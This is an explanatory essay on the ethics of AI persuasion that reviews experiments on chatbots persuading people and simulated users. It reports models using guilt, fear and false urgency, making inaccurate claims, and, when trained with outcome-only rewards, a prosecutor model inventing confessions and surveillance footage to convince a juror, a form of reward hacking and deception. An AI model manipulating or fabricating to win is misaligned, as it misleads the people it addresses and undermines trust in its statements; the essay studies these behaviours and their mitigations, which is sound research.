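The conversations in that experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. Two million conversations of that length would take about 290 canvassers a year, working 1,600 hours each. At the £30 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid the debaters, their wages would be £14 million. A language model could do the work for a small fraction of that sum, but there would no longer be 290 people who might object to an argument or report back what they heard on the doorstep. If the charity has overlooked something important, the same omission will affect all two million conversations.

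Suppose the chatbot talks to two million voters and changes one vote in fifty. Most of the people it talked to have little to complain about, since they had a polite conversation and voted as they would have anyway. But it has changed 40,000 votes, which could decide a close referendum.

Political philosophers have developed this point into an objection to "automated influence", their term for using AI to analyse people's data and target them with messages meant to change their behaviour. They argue from three premises: these systems depend on the data of a whole population, although any one person's data is worth almost nothing; a few companies control the systems; and an effect too small to matter to one person can still change how a population behaves.

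They conclude that the most serious wrong is the concentration of power among people whom the public did not choose and cannot inspect. This holds even if targeted advertising works no better on most individuals than other advertising. It also holds when the powerful mean well, because citizens who depend on someone else's good intentions are not that person's equals.

A related harm is suspicion. If people believe that machines have swayed their neighbours, they have less reason to take their neighbours' opinions seriously, even if they are mistaken about the machines. After a narrow result on the measles law, the losing side could easily say that the chatbot had decided it.

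This objection depends on machines more than the others do, because it requires influence that is cheap, targeted and widespread. Newspaper owners have long had a cruder form of this influence. The objection doesn't require the machine to have intentions.

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that the AI offers genuine arguments for the views its owners want people to accept. There are usually good arguments on several sides of a question, and people rely on one another to supply them. A few companies that can produce arguments in huge quantities could crowd out everyone else in what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". McKenna is less certain about a related worry, drawn from John Stuart Mill, that people who receive their arguments ready-made will eventually understand the issues less well.

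The argument about crowding out requires only that AI be roughly as persuasive as people, as the evidence suggested when McKenna wrote. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues make the argument more pressing, at least for text conversations.

### The case for honest persuasion

The charity's defenders can point out that arguing one side is very ordinary. Barristers, trade unions and vaccine campaigners all do it, and nobody expects them to make their opponents' case. Voters hear the other side from the law's opponents, who are free to knock on doors, write to newspapers or run their own chatbot, and the same language model could probably argue for them just as fluently. If arguing one side wronged the listener, most democratic campaigning would be wrong.

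True information also helps people decide. McKenna argues that it is not irrational to be persuaded by an AI system, because someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has responded to evidence in the normal way. Few people can research every question for themselves. A father who doesn't learn about measles from the chatbot may learn about it from a badly informed friend.

Silence doesn't leave people with a neutral view either. Mitchell and Douglas describe an experiment by van der Linden and others in which some participants learned that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change. The information had no net effect on participants who also saw a petition against that view signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. Mitchell and Douglas use the result to show how easily weak evidence can mislead people. It also gives people with strong evidence a good reason to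 argue for it energetically.

The most serious argument against this view is that declining to use honest automated persuasion can put lives at risk. Honest persuasion can change what people do as well as what they think. In the last of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. If a charity declines to use a truthful chatbot that would get more children vaccinated, some children will catch measles who otherwise would not have. They have a much stronger complaint than a voter who would rather not hear from a chatbot.

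No one knows how many lives are at stake. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, cite studies that use language models against vaccine hesitancy, climate denial and conspiracy theories. They note that most research of this kind measures short-term changes in attitude rather than later behavior.

They also studied transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The people most invested in a theory often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive. Wardle and colleagues list strengthening such people's beliefs among the harms researchers should assess. A health campaign should therefore count the people it puts off as well as those it convinces.

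McKenna considers a case like the charity's, in which health officials use AI to win acceptance for a new vaccine that needs very high uptake to protect everyone. One could try to make this legitimate by requiring true claims, good intentions and a fair balance of arguments. But people who distrust the vaccine will deny that the campaign meets those conditions, and the more often officials use AI this way, the more people may distrust the technology. Officials are also tempted to ignore such conditions. Brown, in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, identifies and criticises a tendency towards covert persuasion in the field.

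The defence is convincing for the claim that the vaccine is safe and works, because the evidence is lopsided and giving both sides equal weight would mislead. It is less convincing for the law, because whether the state should compel parents is partly a question of values, which medical evidence can't settle, and a voter needs to hear the case against compulsion before deciding. The defence also doesn't support writing to people when they are tired or hiding the fines from those who would object, unless honest methods would fail and the stakes are very high.

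### What disclosure and consent would settle

Suppose the charity tells each voter that she is talking to a machine that argues one side, who pays for it, and how it chose its arguments and timing. The machine then talks only to voters who agree to the conversation.

If the charity successfully explains its methods, the objection to hidden influence mostly disappears, because the mother can allow for those methods when she decides. Susser and colleagues warn that a bare notice is not enough. People need to know who is influencing them, by what means and why, but a long explanation may overwhelm them. The charity would probably also be too embarrassed to tell the mother that it writes at ten because she is tired.

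Consent removes most of the objection that nobody asked for the charity's opinion. Mitchell and Douglas accept that someone who seeks advice is ready to hear it, although a stranger may still be the wrong person to give it on a very personal matter.

Disclosure helps less with missing arguments. A voter who knows that the chatbot argues for one side can infer that it has left arguments out, but not which ones. The charity could fix this by having the chatbot name the strongest arguments against the law and say where to read them. The voter could then consider both sides, much as a court does when it hears opposing barristers.

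Telling a voter that the chatbot knows more than she does won't close the gap in their knowledge. Her consent makes the gap easier to accept, as it does when someone consults an expert, but only if she can also get advice from the other side. The charity could also make its chatbot write shorter and slower replies. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, this limit reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points, so a campaign that wants to win has a reason not to adopt it.

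Neither of these answers the objection from scale. Even if two million voters consent for themselves, they can't consent for everyone else who will have to live under the law. Refusing also gives a person little protection, because a company can train a predictive model on perhaps a fifth of the population and use it to make inferences about the rest.

Only collective rules could answer this objection. Many democracies already cap campaign spending, and they could also limit the number of automated conversations or guarantee both sides equal access to the same systems. But a government or company that enforced those rules would decide how much each side could say, which would give it considerable power over the debate.

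## Whether unacceptable tactics persuade better

The four views disagree on four questions that experiments can at least partly answer. Do unacceptable tactics work better than acceptable ones? Does training make systems more likely to use them, and can designers correct this? Can designers or users detect when a system uses them? Does openness with users, or public opinion, determine which tactics a machine may use? The argument that a persuasive goal leads to manipulation depends heavily on the first question.

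How often a persuader uses a tactic doesn't show how well the tactic works. A chatbot could try to make donors feel guilty in every message and raise nothing extra. Another could invent a statistic in one conversation out of a hundred and win a donation each time it did. A company can use the tactic rate to measure how often its system treats people badly, but not whether the bad treatment gets better results, which the argument about rewards depends on.

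### Instructing a chatbot to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again. In the policy experiments, they considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

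About a third of the participants turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI system. Another third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of persuading them to favor one option and instructions not to deceive them or invent information. The rest talked to the same model with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. A language model then searched the policy conversations for the eight cues, which include guilt, fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not.

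Because each conversation contained at least five responses, a rate of 8.8% per response could affect a much larger share of conversations. If the cues fell at random, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one. The cues probably cluster in some conversations, so the true share may be lower. Akbulut and colleagues also ran the model against simulated users, and 22.3% of its responses contained a cue when it had a covert goal, compared with 1.9% when it was only helping the user decide. This supports the view that a persuasive goal leads to some manipulation even when nobody asks for it. All these rates are approximate because the judge is unreliable on borderline cases.

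The researchers measured success separately for people who initially opposed the persuader's position and people who didn't. The first two columns of results below are for the cards and for the model with only a covert goal. "Switched" is the share of opponents who came over to the persuader's side. "Strengthened" is the share of neutral or sympathetic people who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement.

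| Topic and change | Cards | Covert goal only | Instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In the policy experiments, the model instructed to manipulate used the cues more than three times as often, but chance could explain its slightly better results. With only about 500 opponents in each group, the experiments could have missed an advantage of several points. In finance, manipulation was detectably better at strengthening people's views but not at switching them. Both versions of the model did far better than the cards, perhaps because a conversation helped people follow the technical details.

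Health is the one topic where the instructions to manipulate clearly helped, raising the share of opponents who switched sides from 41% to 55%. But the health version with only a covert goal was unusually weak, and did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative health version and 4.3 for the covert-goal version in the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to the material in its instructions and made it less engaging. The instructions to manipulate may therefore have worked partly by making the chatbot more engaging. The researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations, so it is hard to know.

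The researchers also gave people a chance to act, for instance by signing a petition, donating part of a small bonus, staking money on their chosen fund or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The instructions to manipulate made no significant difference on any of these measures compared with the covert goal alone. In the policy experiments, 40% of people who had talked to the manipulative version were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% for the version with only the covert goal and 34% for the cards.

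### Guilt, fear and blame

Because an average over eight cues can hide large differences between them, Akbulut and colleagues checked which cues tended to appear in successful conversations. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged when it appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it set them against another group ("othering and maligning") or undermined their trust in sources such as the news media.

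These associations don't show that guilt backfires or that blaming outsiders works, because the model chose when to use each cue. It may have used guilt after someone had already refused, in which case the refusal would explain the guilt. The researchers also ran many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so some of the associations may be due to chance. Randomly assigning individual cues to conversations would test their effects much better.

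That experiment would be worth doing. A system that searches for whatever works could end up using an unacceptable tactic if even one persuades better than the honest alternatives, and blaming an unpopular group plausibly does.

### India compared with the UK and the US

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other much less often. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act, for example by donating. A company that tested only for changes in belief would have underestimated how likely people in India were to act.

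Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results about manipulation in one country may not hold in another. That is sensible, but these comparisons only weakly support it. They combine everyone in each country, including the people who only read cards, so they could reflect a general difference in how readily people donate or sign things. The policy questions also differed. Indian participants considered topics such as farm subsidies and the minimum wage, while British participants considered topics such as private schools and high-speed rail. To show that manipulation itself works differently in India, researchers would have to measure the difference in effect between the manipulative and non-manipulative versions in each country, then compare the two.

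### Facts against psychological techniques

The eight cues don't cover most plain falsehoods, so a chatbot could avoid all of them and still mislead people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which the researchers also checked the facts. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

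Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The plainest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg and colleagues took most of the others from research on political persuasion:

- present plenty of facts and evidence
- tell stories
- point out that other people, especially similar ones, agree
- connect the issue to the person's moral values, which researchers call moral reframing
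- draw out the person's own views before arguing, a method known as deep canvassing
- use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament
- choose freely among all of these

Instructing the model to present facts worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a plain instruction that specified no method. The next best instruction gained only 1.4 points over the plain one, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than it. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the tactic many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

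This is fairly good news for anyone worried about manipulation, since rational persuasion relies on facts and evidence. The finding is indirect evidence about unacceptable tactics, though, because none of the eight instructions called for guilt, threats or invented dangers. Moral reframing and deep canvassing are methods that a decent human campaigner might use. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also doesn't show that they are weak in general. A machine may be bad at them, for example because people doubt that it is really listening.

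### More claims, and more false ones

The fact-based instruction worked by making the models produce more checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the claims also became less accurate. In conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the fact-based instruction, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

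GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it was instructed to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Someone talking to the fact-heavy version would hear roughly 16 accurate claims and nine or ten inaccurate ones. With other instructions, they would hear at most about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones. The instruction to use facts therefore about doubled the number of accurate claims and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

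Hackenburg and colleagues then found that conversations combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and use of personal information moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all the combinations. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. Another language model, with access to web search, checked the claims. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, though all of these came from a single version of GPT-4o.

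The evidence suggests that the models were more persuasive because they made more claims, rather than because more of their claims were false. The number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had controlled for the total number of claims. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-based instruction. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made up nearly everything might have been more persuasive or much less.

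### What gave AI its lead over expert persuaders

Later experiments comparing AI systems with people support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that, besides elite debaters, AI systems beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points on the 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the best performers in a 1,154-person persuasion tournament by 5.6. None of the 275 people who argued about policy in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI average.

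The human persuaders could use charm, sympathy and personal experience. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed them down and shortened their messages. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

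Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, accounting for 75% of the variation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People could hardly have screened out the false claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation bore almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, presenting many facts persuades people partly by bypassing their judgement, even when every fact is true.

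Guilt is a traditional tool in fundraising, but the researchers told the AI system instead to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. People who talked to it gave 21 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral conversation, while professional canvassers raised giving by about 7 points. A charity can evidently raise money with an AI system without telling it to make people feel guilty. However, the experiment had no version that used guilt, so it doesn't show that guilt would have raised less. Donors also rated the AI system higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions and for making them expect to regret not giving, but these ratings may just reflect that they found it convincing overall.

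### Arguing for a wrong answer

On political questions, both sides usually have something true to say. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead used questions with a right answer, mostly from physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 of them and then discussed five with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Sometimes that answer was wrong, so the adviser had no sound argument for it.

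A persuader arguing for a wrong answer does much better by misleading people than by being honest, since an honest one would have to admit that the other answer is right. When language models argued for wrong answers, 94% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 7% when they argued for right ones. In one of the four experiments, people had typically been about 90% confident of their original answer, but GPT-5 still won them over to the right answer in 78% of final conversations and to the wrong answer in 63%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Human persuaders depended much more on having the right answer, succeeding 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones.

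Truth helped persuasion, but it helped the language model less than one might hope. Learning the correct answer after each conversation protected participants, who then went along with a consistently wrong assistant only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently right one. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and was no less persuasive than the right one. Outside an experiment, voters and patients seldom get the correct answer so soon.

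Jones and colleagues also provide the best reason to doubt that persuaders can do without social tactics. Across 3,563 conversations, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. Flattery isn't one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, so their experiments could have missed its effect. But here too the persuaders chose when to use it. If a chatbot praised people's reasoning as soon as they began to agree, flattery would be associated with success even if it had no effect.

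Some of the false statements served no purpose. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In several conversations the model argued for the right answer but said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres high at that scale, when the correct figure is about 0.04. The false figure made the argument look precise, and a reader who didn't do the calculation would have had no reason to question it.

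### Small stakes and patient readers

The conditions in all these experiments were unusually favourable to long arguments. The researchers recruited people online or from university courses and gave them money or course credit, so most had a reason to keep reading. Someone who receives an unwanted message from a charity may give it three seconds, which can be enough time for a frightening sentence to persuade them but not for a list of 25 facts. Facts may therefore have less of an advantage over emotional pressure in notifications and advertisements than in conversations.

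The stakes were also small. Giving away part of a £1 bonus matters far less than changing a pension or refusing an operation, and people under real strain may be much easier to frighten. Researchers can't ethically put participants under such strain. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used their most adversarial instructions only with simulated users, so the harshest forms of manipulation remain untested on people.

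Most participants also had only one conversation with a given persuader on a given subject, which gave little opportunity for tactics that depend on attachment or wear people down. In the comparison with experts, the AI systems' effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Nobody has compared how long the effects of honest and manipulative persuasion last. If people come to resent having been pressured, manipulation might look worse after a month than after ten minutes.

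### The cost of giving up each tactic

Within these limits, a chatbot told not to use emotional pressure, such as guilt, fear or false urgency, would probably lose little or no persuasiveness in conversations about policy. The loss is less certain in conversations about health, though a better-informed chatbot might recover most of it. This weakens the argument that pursuing a persuasive goal leads to manipulation, at least for the tactics that people most readily recognise as manipulative.

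False and careless claims are a harder problem because they look like acceptable persuasion. A chatbot that cites many statistics appears to be persuading rationally, so a judge looking for threats or appeals to guilt would pass it. The errors can also be unintentional. A conscientious designer might tell a model to use plenty of evidence, and in these experiments that instruction made the models less accurate.

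The figures for GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much less persuasive the model would be if it made only accurate claims. If each claim really adds 0.3 points, removing the nine or ten inaccurate claims from a fact-heavy conversation would reduce its effect by about 3 points. The model moved people by about 12 points on average, so a campaign would notice the loss. This would happen even if lies were no more persuasive than true statements. Unchecked claims are easier to produce in quantity than checked ones, which may be enough for a reward based on belief shift to favour them.

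A designer could make up the difference by giving the model more accurate material, if there are enough true points in the cause's favor. The choice of model also matters. In the 2026 experiments, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so automating persuasion doesn't necessarily make it less accurate.

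## What training for persuasion does to a system's tactics

If a system is rewarded only for changing people's minds, training should teach it to use more of whatever works, including invented claims. Two experiments with simulated persuadees tested this by comparing what a language model wrote before and after it was trained to persuade. Unacceptable tactics usually became more common. The increases were mostly small in the first experiment and very large in the second.

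### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. For the sales task, each model wrote competing pitches for an Amazon product, and GPT-4o-mini chose between the pitches while playing 20 different characters. For the other two tasks, each model wrote campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates and social media posts from news articles. The prompts always included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

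The researchers tried two training methods. In the simpler one, the model learned to imitate whichever message most of the characters preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' comments on both messages. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, where a win rate of 50% would be a tie. The table shows the results for text feedback, with arrows from the values before training to the values after.

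| Task and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
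| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Qwen's posts show the clearest trade of accuracy for popularity. The share containing a figure that wasn't in the article rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts also became more popular on the same task, but they contained fewer invented figures than before. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these results come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

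The categories are rough. "Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. That includes a death toll of 80 in a post when the article gave at least 78, but not an invented quotation without numbers. The populism detector searched for phrases such as "the system is broken", which a candidate might sincerely and reasonably use.

Invented figures can't explain most of the gain in popularity. Such figures appeared in 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Even if every one of those posts won because of the figure and would otherwise have tied, that would account for only about 2.4 of the 7.5 percentage points by which Qwen's win rate exceeded 50%. The rest came from better writing or from tactics that the detectors didn't look for. For Llama's sales pitches, misrepresentation could account for at most 1.3 of 5.9 points. Training for popularity evidently made some unacceptable tactics more common,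 although most of the gain didn't depend on them.

The results also depended on the audience. The 20 characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced them with demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city, misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average. But invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

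One of the trained models, Llama, was tested on people. The 38 participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that a model can become more persuasive to people by practising on simulated ones. It provides little evidence about whether people reward misrepresentation, because very few of the pitches contained any.

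### A prosecutor that earns reward for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, chose a setting where fabrications are easier to identify. A language model plays the prosecutor in a criminal trial from London's Old Bailey, using records from 1674 to 1913, and tries to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor has a numbered list of evidence and three turns to speak. After each turn, the juror replies and gives its estimate of the probability that the defendant is guilty. Any witness or document the prosecutor mentions that does not appear in the case is a fabrication.

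They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 1,121 trials and tested them on 100 others. The reward was almost purely outcome-only:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting belief in the defendant's guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third turn, and f is a score for formatting the answer correctly. A prosecutor that raises the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 plus the small format bonus, whether it used real evidence or a forged confession and whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's instructions call for honesty and describe wrongful convictions as bad, but the reward does not depend on honesty or penalize wrongful convictions.

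The neutral juror starts out 50% sure of guilt, while the stubborn juror starts at 10% and has instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. Against the stubborn juror, 100 training steps raised the average belief shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. After training, both models left this juror about 96% sure of guilt on average, although some of the cases were much weaker than others.

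Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different unacceptable tactics per game, from Wei and colleagues' list of eleven, rose by more than 25%. This increase looks smaller because the measure counts each tactic once per game, however often the prosecutor uses it. The list includes false information, distorted evidence, threats, impersonating an official and dictating what the juror should believe. It doesn't include guilt, fear or time pressure, which this study classes as acceptable, so the results can't show whether training made those more common.

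In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor first cited real evidence, such as the discovery of the clothes under a bed, and the juror's belief rose to 0.45. In its next turn, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera. The trial took place no later than 1913, before such cameras existed.

The stubborn juror drew more of this behaviour than the neutral one. By the end of training, the smaller model gave false information in 73% of games when trained against the neutral juror and in nearly all games when trained against the stubborn one. A likely reason is that a prosecutor who has little real evidence and faces a juror demanding decisive proof can get much further by inventing evidence. A chatbot collecting for a worthless charity likewise has little it can honestly say in the charity's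 favour.

Both models also fabricated substantially more on tasks outside the training, where they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to adopt healthier habits.

### Why fabrication paid

The reward favoured some acceptable tactics as well as unacceptable ones. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which of 42 tactics were associated with larger belief shifts, after adjusting for differences between cases, models and instructions. Distorting evidence, dictating the juror's belief and giving false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgments) were also associated with larger shifts. The models could therefore have improved by arguing better, and to some extent they probably did.

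These associations don't show what changed the juror's mind. In one forgery trial, the prosecutor announced that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher" after the juror had already reported 92%. If prosecutors tend to dictate a belief once they are winning, the tactic will correlate with success even if it has no effect. It is easier to see how fabrication could work, since a signed confession would convince most jurors who thought it was real.

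The juror had every reason to believe the prosecutor, because it had been instructed that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed "is always true". That made a lie about the evidence almost impossible to counter. A human juror would have wondered about the surveillance camera, and a defence lawyer would have asked to see the footage. The experiment shows what a model learns when lying works very well and nobody checks, and those conditions probably account for some of the increase in fabrication.

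Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are not good at detecting lies in political conversations. A voter chatting with a well-informed machine may trust what it says, with no one there to challenge its claims.

The trials came from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers are trying to make simulated persuadees behave more like people, which would make experiments like these more informative. They also warn that such techniques could help someone manipulate vulnerable people, especially if the manipulator knows their weaknesses. A more realistic simulated juror would be a better test of a persuasive system, but a dishonest system could also use it to practice.

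### Whether the model recognised its own inventions

A model acting as prosecutor might invent a letter knowing that it isn't in the evidence, or because it has lost track of what the evidence contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell them apart, they collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. They either asked directly or replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question.

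Fabrications from later in training, such as surveillance footage in a Victorian or Edwardian court, were easier to recognise as false. But late in training, models accepted more fabricated claims as true than they had earlier, even when the claims were identical. Models also made more mistakes during a trial than when asked directly.

Some of the fabrication was therefore probably not deliberate, in the sense that the model would have called the claim true if asked. This makes no difference to the juror, but a designer might hope that teaching the model to recognise fabrications would stop it from making them.

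### Written rules and clean examples

Wei and colleagues tried that remedy and three others, all against the stubborn juror. The easiest was to give the prosecutor written definitions of all 42 tactics, with 31 marked as allowed and 11 as forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this cut the number of unacceptable tactics per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

They then also trained the prosecutor to imitate 614 games in which the judge had found no unacceptable tactic. When the games were the model's own, the reductions were 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger. When they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%.

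Neither remedy held up well once the researchers began rewarding the models for shifting beliefs. A few hundred good examples had improved the models' tactics, but the models soon returned to unacceptable ones under the reward. Those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the others.

The written rules did little to restrain the prosecutor in an assault trial from 1849. In its private reasoning, the prosecutor listed tactics it would avoid, including false claims. It then presented a nonexistent letter dated 1 November, supposedly written a week before the assault, although the assault took place on 3 November. The letter threatened the defendant, but the prosecutor described it as a threat from the defendant.

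### A penalty for each unacceptable tactic

The third remedy changed the reward itself:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f − 0.3(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁)

For each of the eleven unacceptable tactics, x is 1 if the judge finds the tactic anywhere in the game and 0 otherwise. If the judge is reliable, giving false information now produces a net gain only if it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief. The stubborn juror's belief can move by at most 0.9, so using three of the tactics cancels the largest possible gain.

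After 200 training steps, the penalty reduced unacceptable tactics by more than half. The table compares the models with their state before reinforcement learning. The belief-shift figures without a penalty were calculated from the averages above.

| Training | Model | Unacceptable tactics per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Qwen3-4B | up more than 25% | up 76% |
| No penalty | Qwen3-8B | up more than 25% | up 132% |
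| Guidance and penalty | Qwen3-4B | down 56.7% | up 27.3% |
| Guidance and penalty | Qwen3-8B | down 55.3% | up 26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | Qwen3-4B | down 72.1% | up 31.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | Qwen3-8B | down 60.5% | up 48.5% |

The models still became more persuasive with the penalty, but they improved much less than they had without it. The comparison is approximate because the penalised models also had written guidance, so their starting point was slightly different. Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini helped, probably because they gave the model acceptable tactics to build on when unacceptable ones were no longer rewarded. Examples from the model's own games made little difference to the final result.

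Some of the drop in persuasion is desirable. A prosecutor with a weak case should fail, and one that leaves the juror 96% sure on average across a hundred mixed cases is winning convictions that the evidence doesn't justify. The same applies to a charity's or clinic's chatbot. If the honest case for something persuades only half of those who hear it, something is wrong with a system that persuades nearly everyone.

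The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as threats and dictating the juror's belief, more than distortions of the facts. The formula may be one reason. A prosecutor loses 0.3 for giving false information whether it invents one document or six, so cutting back from six to one doesn't reduce the penalty. To avoid the penalty it must give up all six, which together may well be worth more than 0.3. Penalizing each fabricated claim separately might work better, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this or any penalty other than 0.3.

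A half-truth can also escape the penalty, as in the invented example of the charity's chatbot. When the penalised model prosecuted the theft of the sailor's bag, it produced no forged confession and still brought the juror to 0.82 after two turns. In those turns it left out the testimony of one defendant's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. That testimony might have helped the defence, but leaving out evidence isn't one of the eleven tactics.

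### Spotting fabrications without avoiding them

For the fourth remedy, Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor to recognise fabrications while it was learning to persuade. They showed it claims in the middle of a trial and trained it to label each one true or false. Some false claims were fabrications from earlier games. Fabrications tended to be shorter, so to keep the model from relying on length alone, the researchers also included false claims made by changing one detail in real evidence, and true claims that paraphrased the evidence.

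The models learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but they still used about as many unacceptable tactics per game as models trained only to persuade. The penalty cut unacceptable tactics by more than half but did not significantly improve the models' ability to identify fabrications.

This is the clearest evidence so far that sorting tactics and choosing them are separate abilities. A model can label a forged letter correctly when asked and still write one when forgery is rewarded. Another can learn to forge fewer letters without getting better at recognising them. The first resembles the competent fraudster and the second the honest leaflet program of the 1990s, even though both models have the same size and design and were trained on the same trials.

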